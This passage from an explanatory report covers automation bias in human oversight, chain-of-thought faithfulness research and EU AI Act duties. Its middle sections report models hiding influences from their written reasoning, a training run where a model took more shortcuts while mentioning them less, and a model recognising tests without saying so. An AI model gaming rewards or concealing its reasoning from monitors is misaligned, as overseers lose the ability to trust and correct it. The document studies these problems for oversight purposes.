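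The last two apartments were unusual. The researchers invented one, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both versions of the model added $350,000 per bathroom, so they priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the formula, including the $350,000, stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model estimated its price best, and those who could see the formula did worst. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to those of typical American homes, gave much the same results.

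### Why a visible formula made things worse

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload played a part, because people busy with a formula pay less attention to what is odd about the apartment. They also suspect an anchoring effect, in which a number people have just seen or written pulls their next estimate towards it. Participants who could see the formula guessed the model's inflated price fairly accurately, and then had that guess in front of them as they gave their own estimate. Those who couldn't see the formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that its price would be lower.

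In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model. Seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people did not have to guess the model's output, which removed one source of anchoring. Some of them also saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who saw no warning, those shown the formula again stayed closer to the model's inflated price. People who saw the warning moved further from that price, and seeing the formula made no significant difference for them.

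The warning's success fits the overload explanation, but a formula with two features gives people little to take in. Alternatively, people who learn a simple formula may begin to price apartments the same way. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who had seen the two-feature formula gave estimates for new apartments that were unusually close to the model's predictions, before seeing those predictions. An employee who has used the points table at Lind's bank for a year might likewise mark down a recent arrival without looking at the score.

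The participants were members of the public who had little at stake, since they were paid the same however well they did. The researchers also used the visible formula, seeing that it gave a bathroom a high value and designing an apartment to exploit this. An auditor who studies a model in advance can do the same, but an overseer has to notice the problem while working through a caseload.

### Laws that rely on a human overseer

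*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares this kind of evidence with what governments expect of overseers. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents, and found three approaches to human oversight.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by a computer | 20 | An organisation can add a token reviewer |
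| Stress that officials may use their discretion | 14 | Officials often reject good advice and accept bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Explanations do not reliably help, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it |

Green concludes that people rarely perform the oversight these policies call for. American judges, for example, often override a risk score that favours release, and their overrides are harsher for black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Green acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

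Agency staff who are asked to find an algorithm's mistakes have a difficult task because the agency adopted the algorithm to predict better than they do.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court gave judges the task of catching an algorithm's errors when it allowed COMPAS scores with a written warning. Green points out that the ruling contradicts itself, because a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, yet the court upheld Loomis's sentence because the score had supposedly changed nothing. Automation bias persists even when people are explicitly told to check the machine. In simulated cases, seeing a risk score also led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. Those studies did not test Wisconsin's warning, but they give little reason to rely on it.

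Green also complains that overseers take the blame for decisions made above them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green proposes that an agency justify both the algorithm and the human oversight in a written report before using either. The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the kind of decision being made. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could make most decisions alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. For cases in between, the agency would need evidence that people decide better with the algorithm and can oversee it. It would test this with laypeople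 and then with its own staff, whom it would keep monitoring after the launch.

The agency would then publish the report and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure, under which city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

Green also doubts that people who review a decision after a complaint will do much better. The evidence for this is weaker, because most experiments give participants roughly the same facts as the model. A reviewer who hears a complaint may receive new facts, as van Terheyden's outside reviewer did.

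### Professionals and a discriminatory recommendation

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. The 1,411 participants worked in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany, and each made 12 choices between two applicants.

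The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The hiring professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if theirs had repaid more. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and showed them how the AI graded each characteristic.

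The participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and rated the two as equally fair. The discriminatory AI still influenced their choices. Participants without an AI somewhat favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men and chose fewer Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but did not stop German participants from favouring Germans.

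| | Sums solved, applicant chosen | Sums solved, applicant recommended | Loan repaid, applicant chosen | Loan repaid, applicant recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59.1 | – | 109.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Discriminatory AI | 59.9 | 64.8 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment. The table supports them, since people would have earned more by following either AI. But the models had learned from the same pool of applicants, so their advice may have been better than it would be for new applicants. The participants without an AI did no better than chance, which suggests that their professional experience helped them little in guessing who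 was good at sums.

The results are more troubling for fairness than for accuracy. An overseer can reject many recommendations and still discriminate in the same direction as the software's recommendations. In later interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

### Doctors who had the right answer and gave it up

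Doctors have shown much stronger automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

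Newer trials use language models, which can give reasons and cite sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) asked 46 physicians dermatology questions. The physicians answered alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The risk of false reliance appears in the cases where the physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right.

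| | A source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were more willing to accept the model's answer when a source seemed to support it, whether the answer was right or wrong. The bottom row covers only 48 decisions. The physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the model, so those already unsure of their own answer may have been more likely both to see support for the model's answer and to switch to it. Even so, many physicians abandoned a correct answer that they had committed to before seeing the model's.

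### Whether explanations help

The most favourable evidence for explanations among the recent trials comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those with no AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

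Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice do not clearly support their conclusion that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists find its mistakes. Radiologists followed about 30 per cent of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and between 25 and 31 per cent when they saw little or none. The model was also right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75 per cent when it did not. The advantage of seeing the reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but disappeared when they counted only cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong.

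Some radiologists saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they chose it 63 to 80 per cent of the time. This format seems to have discouraged critical thinking, even though a list of alternatives might be expected to encourage it.

Other research is less encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that explanations added nothing further. Another meta-analysis, of 106 experiments, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice did not solve the problem.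 *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased output greatly reduced the benefit doctors got from a language model when diagnosing rare blood diseases, and that adding the model's reasoning did not restore it.

Later studies partly support the 2018 finding. They show that an explanation can make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong, which improves results when the advice is usually right. They do not show that seeing more of a model always makes people worse at catching errors.

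### What does help

Having people decide before they see the algorithm's advice is among the best-supported measures. Mishra and colleagues report that such measures, which make people think before they accept advice, reduce overreliance but take more effort. They don't always work, as the dermatology trial showed. The order isn't always decisive either. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which doctors made better diagnoses whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

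Overseers who decide first also have to do the whole job themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people asked to oversee software that marked tests mostly started marking the tests themselves. This gives an independent check, but an organisation that bought the software to save staff time will be reluctant to pay for it.

A warning about an unusual case worked well for the three-bathroom apartment, where the researchers knew in advance what was wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect such cases. That model could flag a strange combination of facts, but the debt on Lind's file was an ordinary entry that belonged to someone else.

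Equally good models often disagree about the same person, so flagging disagreement might also help. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of this with 240 people who judged used-car prices. The AI combined an assessment of the car's photographs with one of its specifications, and some participants could see both. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the AI more. When they conflicted, people behaved as if they had not seen the conflict. The researchers had set the AI to be right 75 per cent of the time in both cases, so it was reasonable to ignore the conflict but a mistake to trust the AI more when the assessments agreed.

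A flag's usefulness depends on how often the software is wrong when it flags a decision and when it doesn't. Suppose software recommends 1,000 refusals, and 30 are wrong. It flags 24 of the wrong ones and 97 of the correct ones.

| | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| Not flagged | 6 | 873 | 0.7% |

An overseer who reversed every flagged refusal would fix 24 mistakes and make 97 new ones. Overseers who know these figures can treat a flag as a reason to open the file. People do not reliably work out such rates themselves. Green cites a study in which London police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. But none of the experiments described here isolated the effect of telling overseers the error rate, and overseers cannot tell from an overall rate which cases are wrong.

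Feedback also does not ensure that people catch errors. Participants in the apartment experiments missed the model's mistakes even after learning ten real prices. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The European professionals still wanted to know how their choices had turned out, because without that information they could hardly tell whether their overrides were good.

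Making people aware of their own bias may help a little. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington experiment in which people's hiring choices reflected the AI's bias. The bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations.

An independent way to check the recommendation may be the most useful aid. According to Mishra and colleagues, whether people can verify a claim themselves predicts their reliance on AI better than whether they get an explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to the machine when its output is harder to check. In Robodebt, for example, fortnightly payslips would have helped an officer check a debt more than the formula would have.

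### From the laboratory to the office

Most of these experiments show people errors far more often than good software would make them. The mammogram suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases (30%). In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of software for reading lung samples, the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (about 2.3%). The trial recorded only 12 readings in which a pathologist made a harmful error by adopting the software's mistake.

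The harm from automation bias depends heavily on how often the algorithm is wrong. The very experienced radiologists were about 37 percentage points less accurate when a suggestion was wrong. If they stayed equally alert, that drop would mean about 110 more misreadings per 1,000 cases when 300 suggestions are wrong, but only about 8 when 23 are wrong. They might be less alert at the lower error rate, because people who rarely find a mistake have less reason to keep looking.

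Other differences between experiments and real work could raise or lower the share of errors caught. A benefits official may know the local employers and can telephone the applicant, which no participant in an online experiment can do. The official may also have a queue of cases and a manager who tracks how many are finished. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on artificial checking tasks remote from overseers' actual work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework in which catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is and whether the overseer can intervene effectively. All of these vary between workplaces, so a benefits agency cannot assume that its officials will do as well as the pathologists or as badly as the radiologists. To meet Green's requirement that an agency test its own staff, it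 could mix cases with known errors into their normal workload and count how many they catch.

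## Language models that write reasons for their decisions

Some of the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial read a language model's reasoning before they accepted or rejected its diagnosis. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. It can write reasons for a decision about anyone whose file it receives, which people who got unexplained Robodebt notices did not have. But the model generates its reasons in the same way as the decision, and they can leave out the fact that decided the result.

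The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes AI systems that now often work as agents, searching the web and running code by themselves, and lists financial services among the high-stakes settings where organisations may use them. In the grant-evaluation proposal discussed earlier, a funding agency has a model assess applications. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models on deciding which job candidates to interview, which loans to approve and which students to admit.

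Nobody can survey a language model that writes reasons for its decisions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. Reading out the smallest model's parameters at one per second would take about 127 years, and few of them would mean anything on their own.

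### Planting a hint

Written reasoning is faithful if it reports what affected the answer. Researchers can't simply look up what affected it, so they add a known influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose an agency's model assesses Ana Ruiz, an invented applicant for a hardship grant.

1. The researchers run the model on her file, and it approves the grant.
2. They add an email in which a former caseworker calls her "difficult", and run it again.
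3. If the model now refuses, they take the email to have changed the answer.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the email.

The faithfulness rate is the share of changed decisions in which the reasoning mentions the hint. If the email changes 200 decisions out of 1,000 and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of those 200, the rate is 25 per cent.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they hinted at one answer by arranging the options in a pattern or attributing that answer to an expert. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent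 of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Unfaithful reasoning, which left out the hint, was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so an overseer should not treat length as a sign that reasoning is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for a newer DeepSeek model. How a model was trained affected its rate more than its size did. The rates also depended on how answers were classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 changed answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

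Young also compared the reasoning that models write before answering with the answer the user sees. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. The first figure may overstate how often the models acknowledged the hint's influence, because a keyword can appear without any such acknowledgement. Still, an applicant normally receives only the answer, the less informative of the two texts.

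### Influences that arrive in the file

Laboratory tests usually put hints in the user's message, but a model that handles benefit claims would find most of its information in documents it retrieves. The experiment by Gema and colleagues is closer to that situation. They gave models information about a user's preferences, such as political leaning, either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool fetched. Some versions stated the preference outright, and others left the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history.

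They then counted answers that followed the preference although the reasoning never recorded a decision to do so:

share adopted without mention = share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that mention it).

If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 30 of them, the result is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20 per cent.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference arrived through a tool than in a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and less often when they had to infer it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tool and message. The models were answering opinion questions, for example on resettling refugees, so the rates may not carry over to grant decisions. But a remark buried in an attachment to Ruiz's file is the kind of influence these models were least likely to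 mention.

### A training run that made the reasoning less candid

Developers might hope to train models out of bad conduct by lowering their training scores when their reasoning shows signs of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a good score without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes a test but doesn't work.

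Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Over the course of training, the language of shortcuts in the reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the 26 per cent reflects a rise in the shortcuts themselves, then for every 1,000 at the start the figures would be roughly these:

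| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Not mentioned in the reasoning | 112 | 459 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |

An overseer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the problem got worse. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If an employer trained its hiring model never to mention age, its rejection letters could omit age even though its decisions still depended on it.

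### Translating a model's internal activity

If the reasoning can't be trusted, an auditor might prefer to look inside the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Training rewards close reconstruction, on the idea that the second copy can succeed only if the description contains real information, but it does not directly reward descriptions for being true.

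Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method produced evidence, supported by other methods, that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. The descriptions can also include a user's gender or occupation when the model could have inferred it from context. This would be relevant to a discrimination investigation, but it shows only that the information was present in the model. An auditor can test whether the information affected a decision by changing the input.

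*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from trying to explain neural networks fully, which had proved difficult, to work of more immediate use for safety. Translation into text was going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

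According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates measured on downloadable models by Young and by Gema and colleagues may therefore be too favourable for the newest systems.

### Auditing a model that can change its answer

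A points table gives the same applicant the same score every time. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from those it calculates to be likely, so two runs on an identical file can end in different decisions. Developers can set this randomness to zero, as Young did, but small differences in how the hardware does the calculations can still change the text.

Suppose an auditor runs Ruiz's file 200 times with the caseworker's email and 200 times without it. The model refuses her 110 times (55 per cent) with the email and 70 times (35 per cent) without it. Chance would hardly ever produce a gap that wide, so the email affects the decision. The auditor would have learned almost nothing from one run of each version. The two results would differ about half the time at these refusal rates, but also half the time if the email had no effect and the model refused her at random in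 half of all runs.

An auditor can apply the same idea across many applicants. *Biases in the Blind Spot* uses a statistical test for matched pairs to find factors that shift a model's decisions but don't appear in its reasoning. Suppose the auditor prepares two versions of each of 2,500 loan applications, one in formal English and one in casual English. The model approves 60 people only in the formal version and 30 only in the casual one. If style made no difference, those 90 would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur only about twice in a thousand tries. That is convincing if the auditor tested ten factors, but not if they tested a hundred, because with so many tests a few will look striking by chance. The method therefore requires stronger evidence as the number of factors grows.

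It also excludes any factor that the reasoning mentions. In the hiring test, for instance, Spanish-language ability affected one model's decisions, and that model's reasoning mentioned it. Such a factor may still be unfair, but a reader could find it in the reasoning without an experiment.

### What Ruiz would need for a challenge

Ruiz can't contest the decision properly if the agency can't recreate the conditions under which the model made it. Suppliers replace their models often, and next month's version might approve her for reasons that have nothing to do with her complaint. The agency therefore needs to keep the exact version available, and it could use signed hashes like those in the grant-evaluation proposal to prove it is the right one. It also needs to store its instructions to the model, the randomness settings, the full written reasoning and every document the model retrieved.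 If it stored only her application form, nobody reviewing the case would see the email.

With these records, a reviewer can remove the email or correct a wrong figure and rerun the model many times, since it doesn't always give the same answer. This is an adapted form of the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want for applicants.

The agency must also decide in advance which run counts. Otherwise an official could repeat the assessment until it refused Ruiz, and she could ask for repeats until it approved her. Fixing the model's random choices would make her result repeatable but no less arbitrary, since it would only preserve one random draw. Taking the majority result of several runs helps more. If the model refuses her in 60 per cent of runs, a majority of 11 runs would refuse her about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But the refusal could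 still be wrong even if the runs were consistent or separate models agreed on it.

### Approving a decision by checking its reasons

An overseer who has to approve the decision to refuse Ruiz can treat each reason as a claim to verify. The model writes that her monthly income of €2,150 is above the limit of €2,000, and that her rent receipts are inconsistent. The overseer can compare the income with her payslips, look up the limit in the regulations and read the receipts.

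How much the hidden email matters depends on the law. If officials must refuse everyone above the income limit and her income is €2,150, the refusal is correct whatever else influenced the model. If officials may make exceptions for hardship, the email could be the reason she didn't get one, and nobody could tell this from true statements about her income.

The overseer has to check the source documents as well as the model's account of them. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined whether models stay true to a source text. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet argued in 65.1 per cent of its reasoning that the source was misinformation, then produced an output that departed from it. This would have looked like responsible caution to someone who read only the reasoning.

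### Reasons that help without being complete

Like language models, people give reasons that don't fully explain their decisions. Nobody could test, for example, how far the COMPAS score had swayed the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis. Institutions still require written reasons from judges and officials because people can show that a stated reason is false, irrelevant or unlawful. People can also challenge inconsistent decisions, for example by asking an agency that refused one person for exceeding an income limit why it approved another who also exceeded it.

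All of that also applies to a language model's reasons, so rejecting them for being incomplete might seem a double standard. An auditor can also run the model again without the score, which can't be done with a judge. But a hidden bias in a model may affect every applicant in the country, far more people than a judge's hidden prejudice affects in one courtroom.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly argues for monitoring AI systems' reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour. Like every other known method, this will miss some cases, and the paper recommends using it alongside others.

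Incomplete reasons are more useful to an auditor than to an applicant. Suppose age was decisive in 100 of an agency's 1,000 refusals, and the reasoning mentions it in 25 of those, the rate that Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An auditor who reads all 1,000 will find 25 mentions of age, more than enough to justify an investigation. An applicant whose reasons do not mention age learns very little, because the probability that age was decisive in her case falls only from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent (75 of the remaining 975 refusals).

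## The EU AI Act: a law that asks for several properties together

Ana Ruiz can properly challenge the agency's refusal only if the agency kept good records and its overseer could override the model's recommendation. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes many such precautions legal duties, but most of the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027.

The Act follows product safety law. It places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system, and fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In Ruiz's case, the provider is a software company and the deployer is the benefits agency. The Act relies mainly on records that authorities can inspect and overseers who can intervene. It gives less to the person affected, and it does not require a model simple enough for anyone to follow.

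| Article | Property it mainly serves | Who has the duty or right |
|---|---|---|
| 12: logs | Auditable | The provider |
| 13: instructions | Surveyable, but only in part | The provider, towards the deployer |
| 14: human oversight | Sanctionable (approval) | The provider, for the benefit of the overseer |
| 26: using the system | Auditable, sanctionable (approval) | The deployer |
| 27: impact assessment | Auditable | Public bodies and some private deployers |
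| 85: complaints | Sanctionable (penalty) | Anyone |
| 86: explanations | Contestable | The person affected, from the deployer |
| 99: fines | Sanctionable (penalty) | National authorities |

### Which systems count as high-risk

These duties mostly concern high-risk systems. Some are parts of regulated products, such as surgical robots. Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets essential public benefits. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also mentions software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers.

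A provider can conclude that a system used for a listed purpose is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. It must document this assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it. A model that recommends refusing benefits would be very unlikely to qualify for this exemption. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging at all.

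### Logs and instructions

Article 12 of the Act (European Commission online edition) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 12 lists the minimum contents, including the database searched and the people who verified a match. It lists no minimum contents for a benefits model, so a log might record the time and result of Ruiz's assessment but omit the email that called her "difficult".

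Logs can also miss what the overseer did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that current logging focuses on inputs, outputs and model versions, while many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. The log of Ruiz's case could show that someone approved the refusal, but not whether they had opened her rent receipts. Article 12 also does not entitle Ruiz to see the log.

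Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. If the provider knows that stray remarks in attachments influence the model, the overseer should be able to read about it there. The instructions need to cover performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". They must help the agency interpret the system's output, which is a much weaker requirement than letting someone trace a decision through the whole model. The instructions are for deployers, so this article gives Ruiz no right to them.

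### What Article 14 requires for the overseer

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
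- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on;
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The overseer in Ruiz's case would therefore need to know that the model's answers can vary between runs and that its written reasons can be incomplete. The power to override is the most useful to Ruiz, because the overseer could grant her a hardship exception even if the model recommended refusal.

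The stop button is better suited to a robot arm, where stopping may remove the danger, than to a benefits system, where stopping could leave thousands of people waiting for money. The agency would need staff who could decide the cases without the system.

Article 14 requires the provider to make intervention possible, but does not require anyone to approve each refusal. For remote biometric identification, however, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. A benefits agency could satisfy Article 14 with an overseer who monitors the system as a whole and never looks at Ruiz's file, although other laws might still entitle her to a human decision.

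### Designing for someone else's staff

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They point out that the provider must make overseers aware of this bias, even though it occurs among the deployer's staff and its causes include motivation and working conditions as well as software design.

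During the drafting, the European Parliament referred to experiments on automation bias and called for safe design and training to "overcome" it. The final text requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, and the experiments described earlier give little reason to think awareness is enough. Enforcement would also be difficult, because an authority would usually need to know the right decision to prove that an overseer relied too much on the model. If officials have discretion over hardship cases, there may be no single right answer for Ruiz.

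A provider can still do quite a lot through design. It could make the software withhold its recommendation until the overseer has recorded a view, and block batch approvals like those at Cigna. But it can't decide how many cases each overseer gets, or stop a manager from giving lower ratings to overseers who disagree with the model.

Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for some of this. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but is free to organise its own resources. Enough time to read a file could count as support, though the article does not mention time. It also does not expressly protect overseers who disagree with the system. Green proposes testing whether staff catch errors, but Article 26 does not require this.

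Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. If it did, a provider might have to show that people using its software caught a reasonable share of planted errors, but it would need the deployer's cooperation to find out whether the deployer's staff performed equally well.

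### Before and during the agency's use of the system

The deployer must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. If Ruiz's case reaches an investigator after nine months, the logs may already be gone. If the agency has reason to think the system poses a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

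Where the agency controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. The relevance requirement might exclude the email calling Ruiz "difficult", but it would not exclude a wrong income figure, because income is relevant to the decision.

Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that they find missing from the EU's database of such systems. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Ruiz would therefore learn that the agency used AI, but Article 26 does not require the notice to include the data used or the reason for the refusal.

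Before using the system for the first time, the agency must assess its effects on fundamental rights. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The assessment must describe the groups likely to be affected, the risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the agency will do if those risks materialize, including how people can complain.

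An honest assessment of Robodebt would have had to mention people with uneven earnings, but the department that hid averaging from Cabinet could have left it out of the assessment too. Under Article 27, the agency must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not have to wait for its approval. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so a country could demand more rigorous scrutiny before its public bodies use a system.

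### After the refusal

Once the agency refuses Ruiz, Article 86 entitles her to a "clear and meaningful" explanation from the agency of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the refusal affects her legally or in a similarly significant way, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, as the GDPR does for solely automated decisions. It also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output, so the agency can't avoid explaining a refusal by having an employee sign it. But AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, published an opinion article arguing that the right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and remains secondary to the GDPR.

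Article 86 does not expressly give Ruiz a copy of her file, a new decision or a chance to test the model. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Even a well-meaning agency could struggle to provide such an explanation if it has only the model's written reasons to pass on.

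Ruiz, an advice centre or another organisation can also complain to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. Article 85, reprinted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, requires the authority to take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but not to decide whether Ruiz should get her grant. She needs to use the ordinary appeal system for that, and the European Commission's *Recital 170* leaves that system in place.

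An equality body investigating discrimination across many refusals can request documents about the system through the market surveillance authority.

### Who pays a fine

Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of most duties on providers and deployers. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000.

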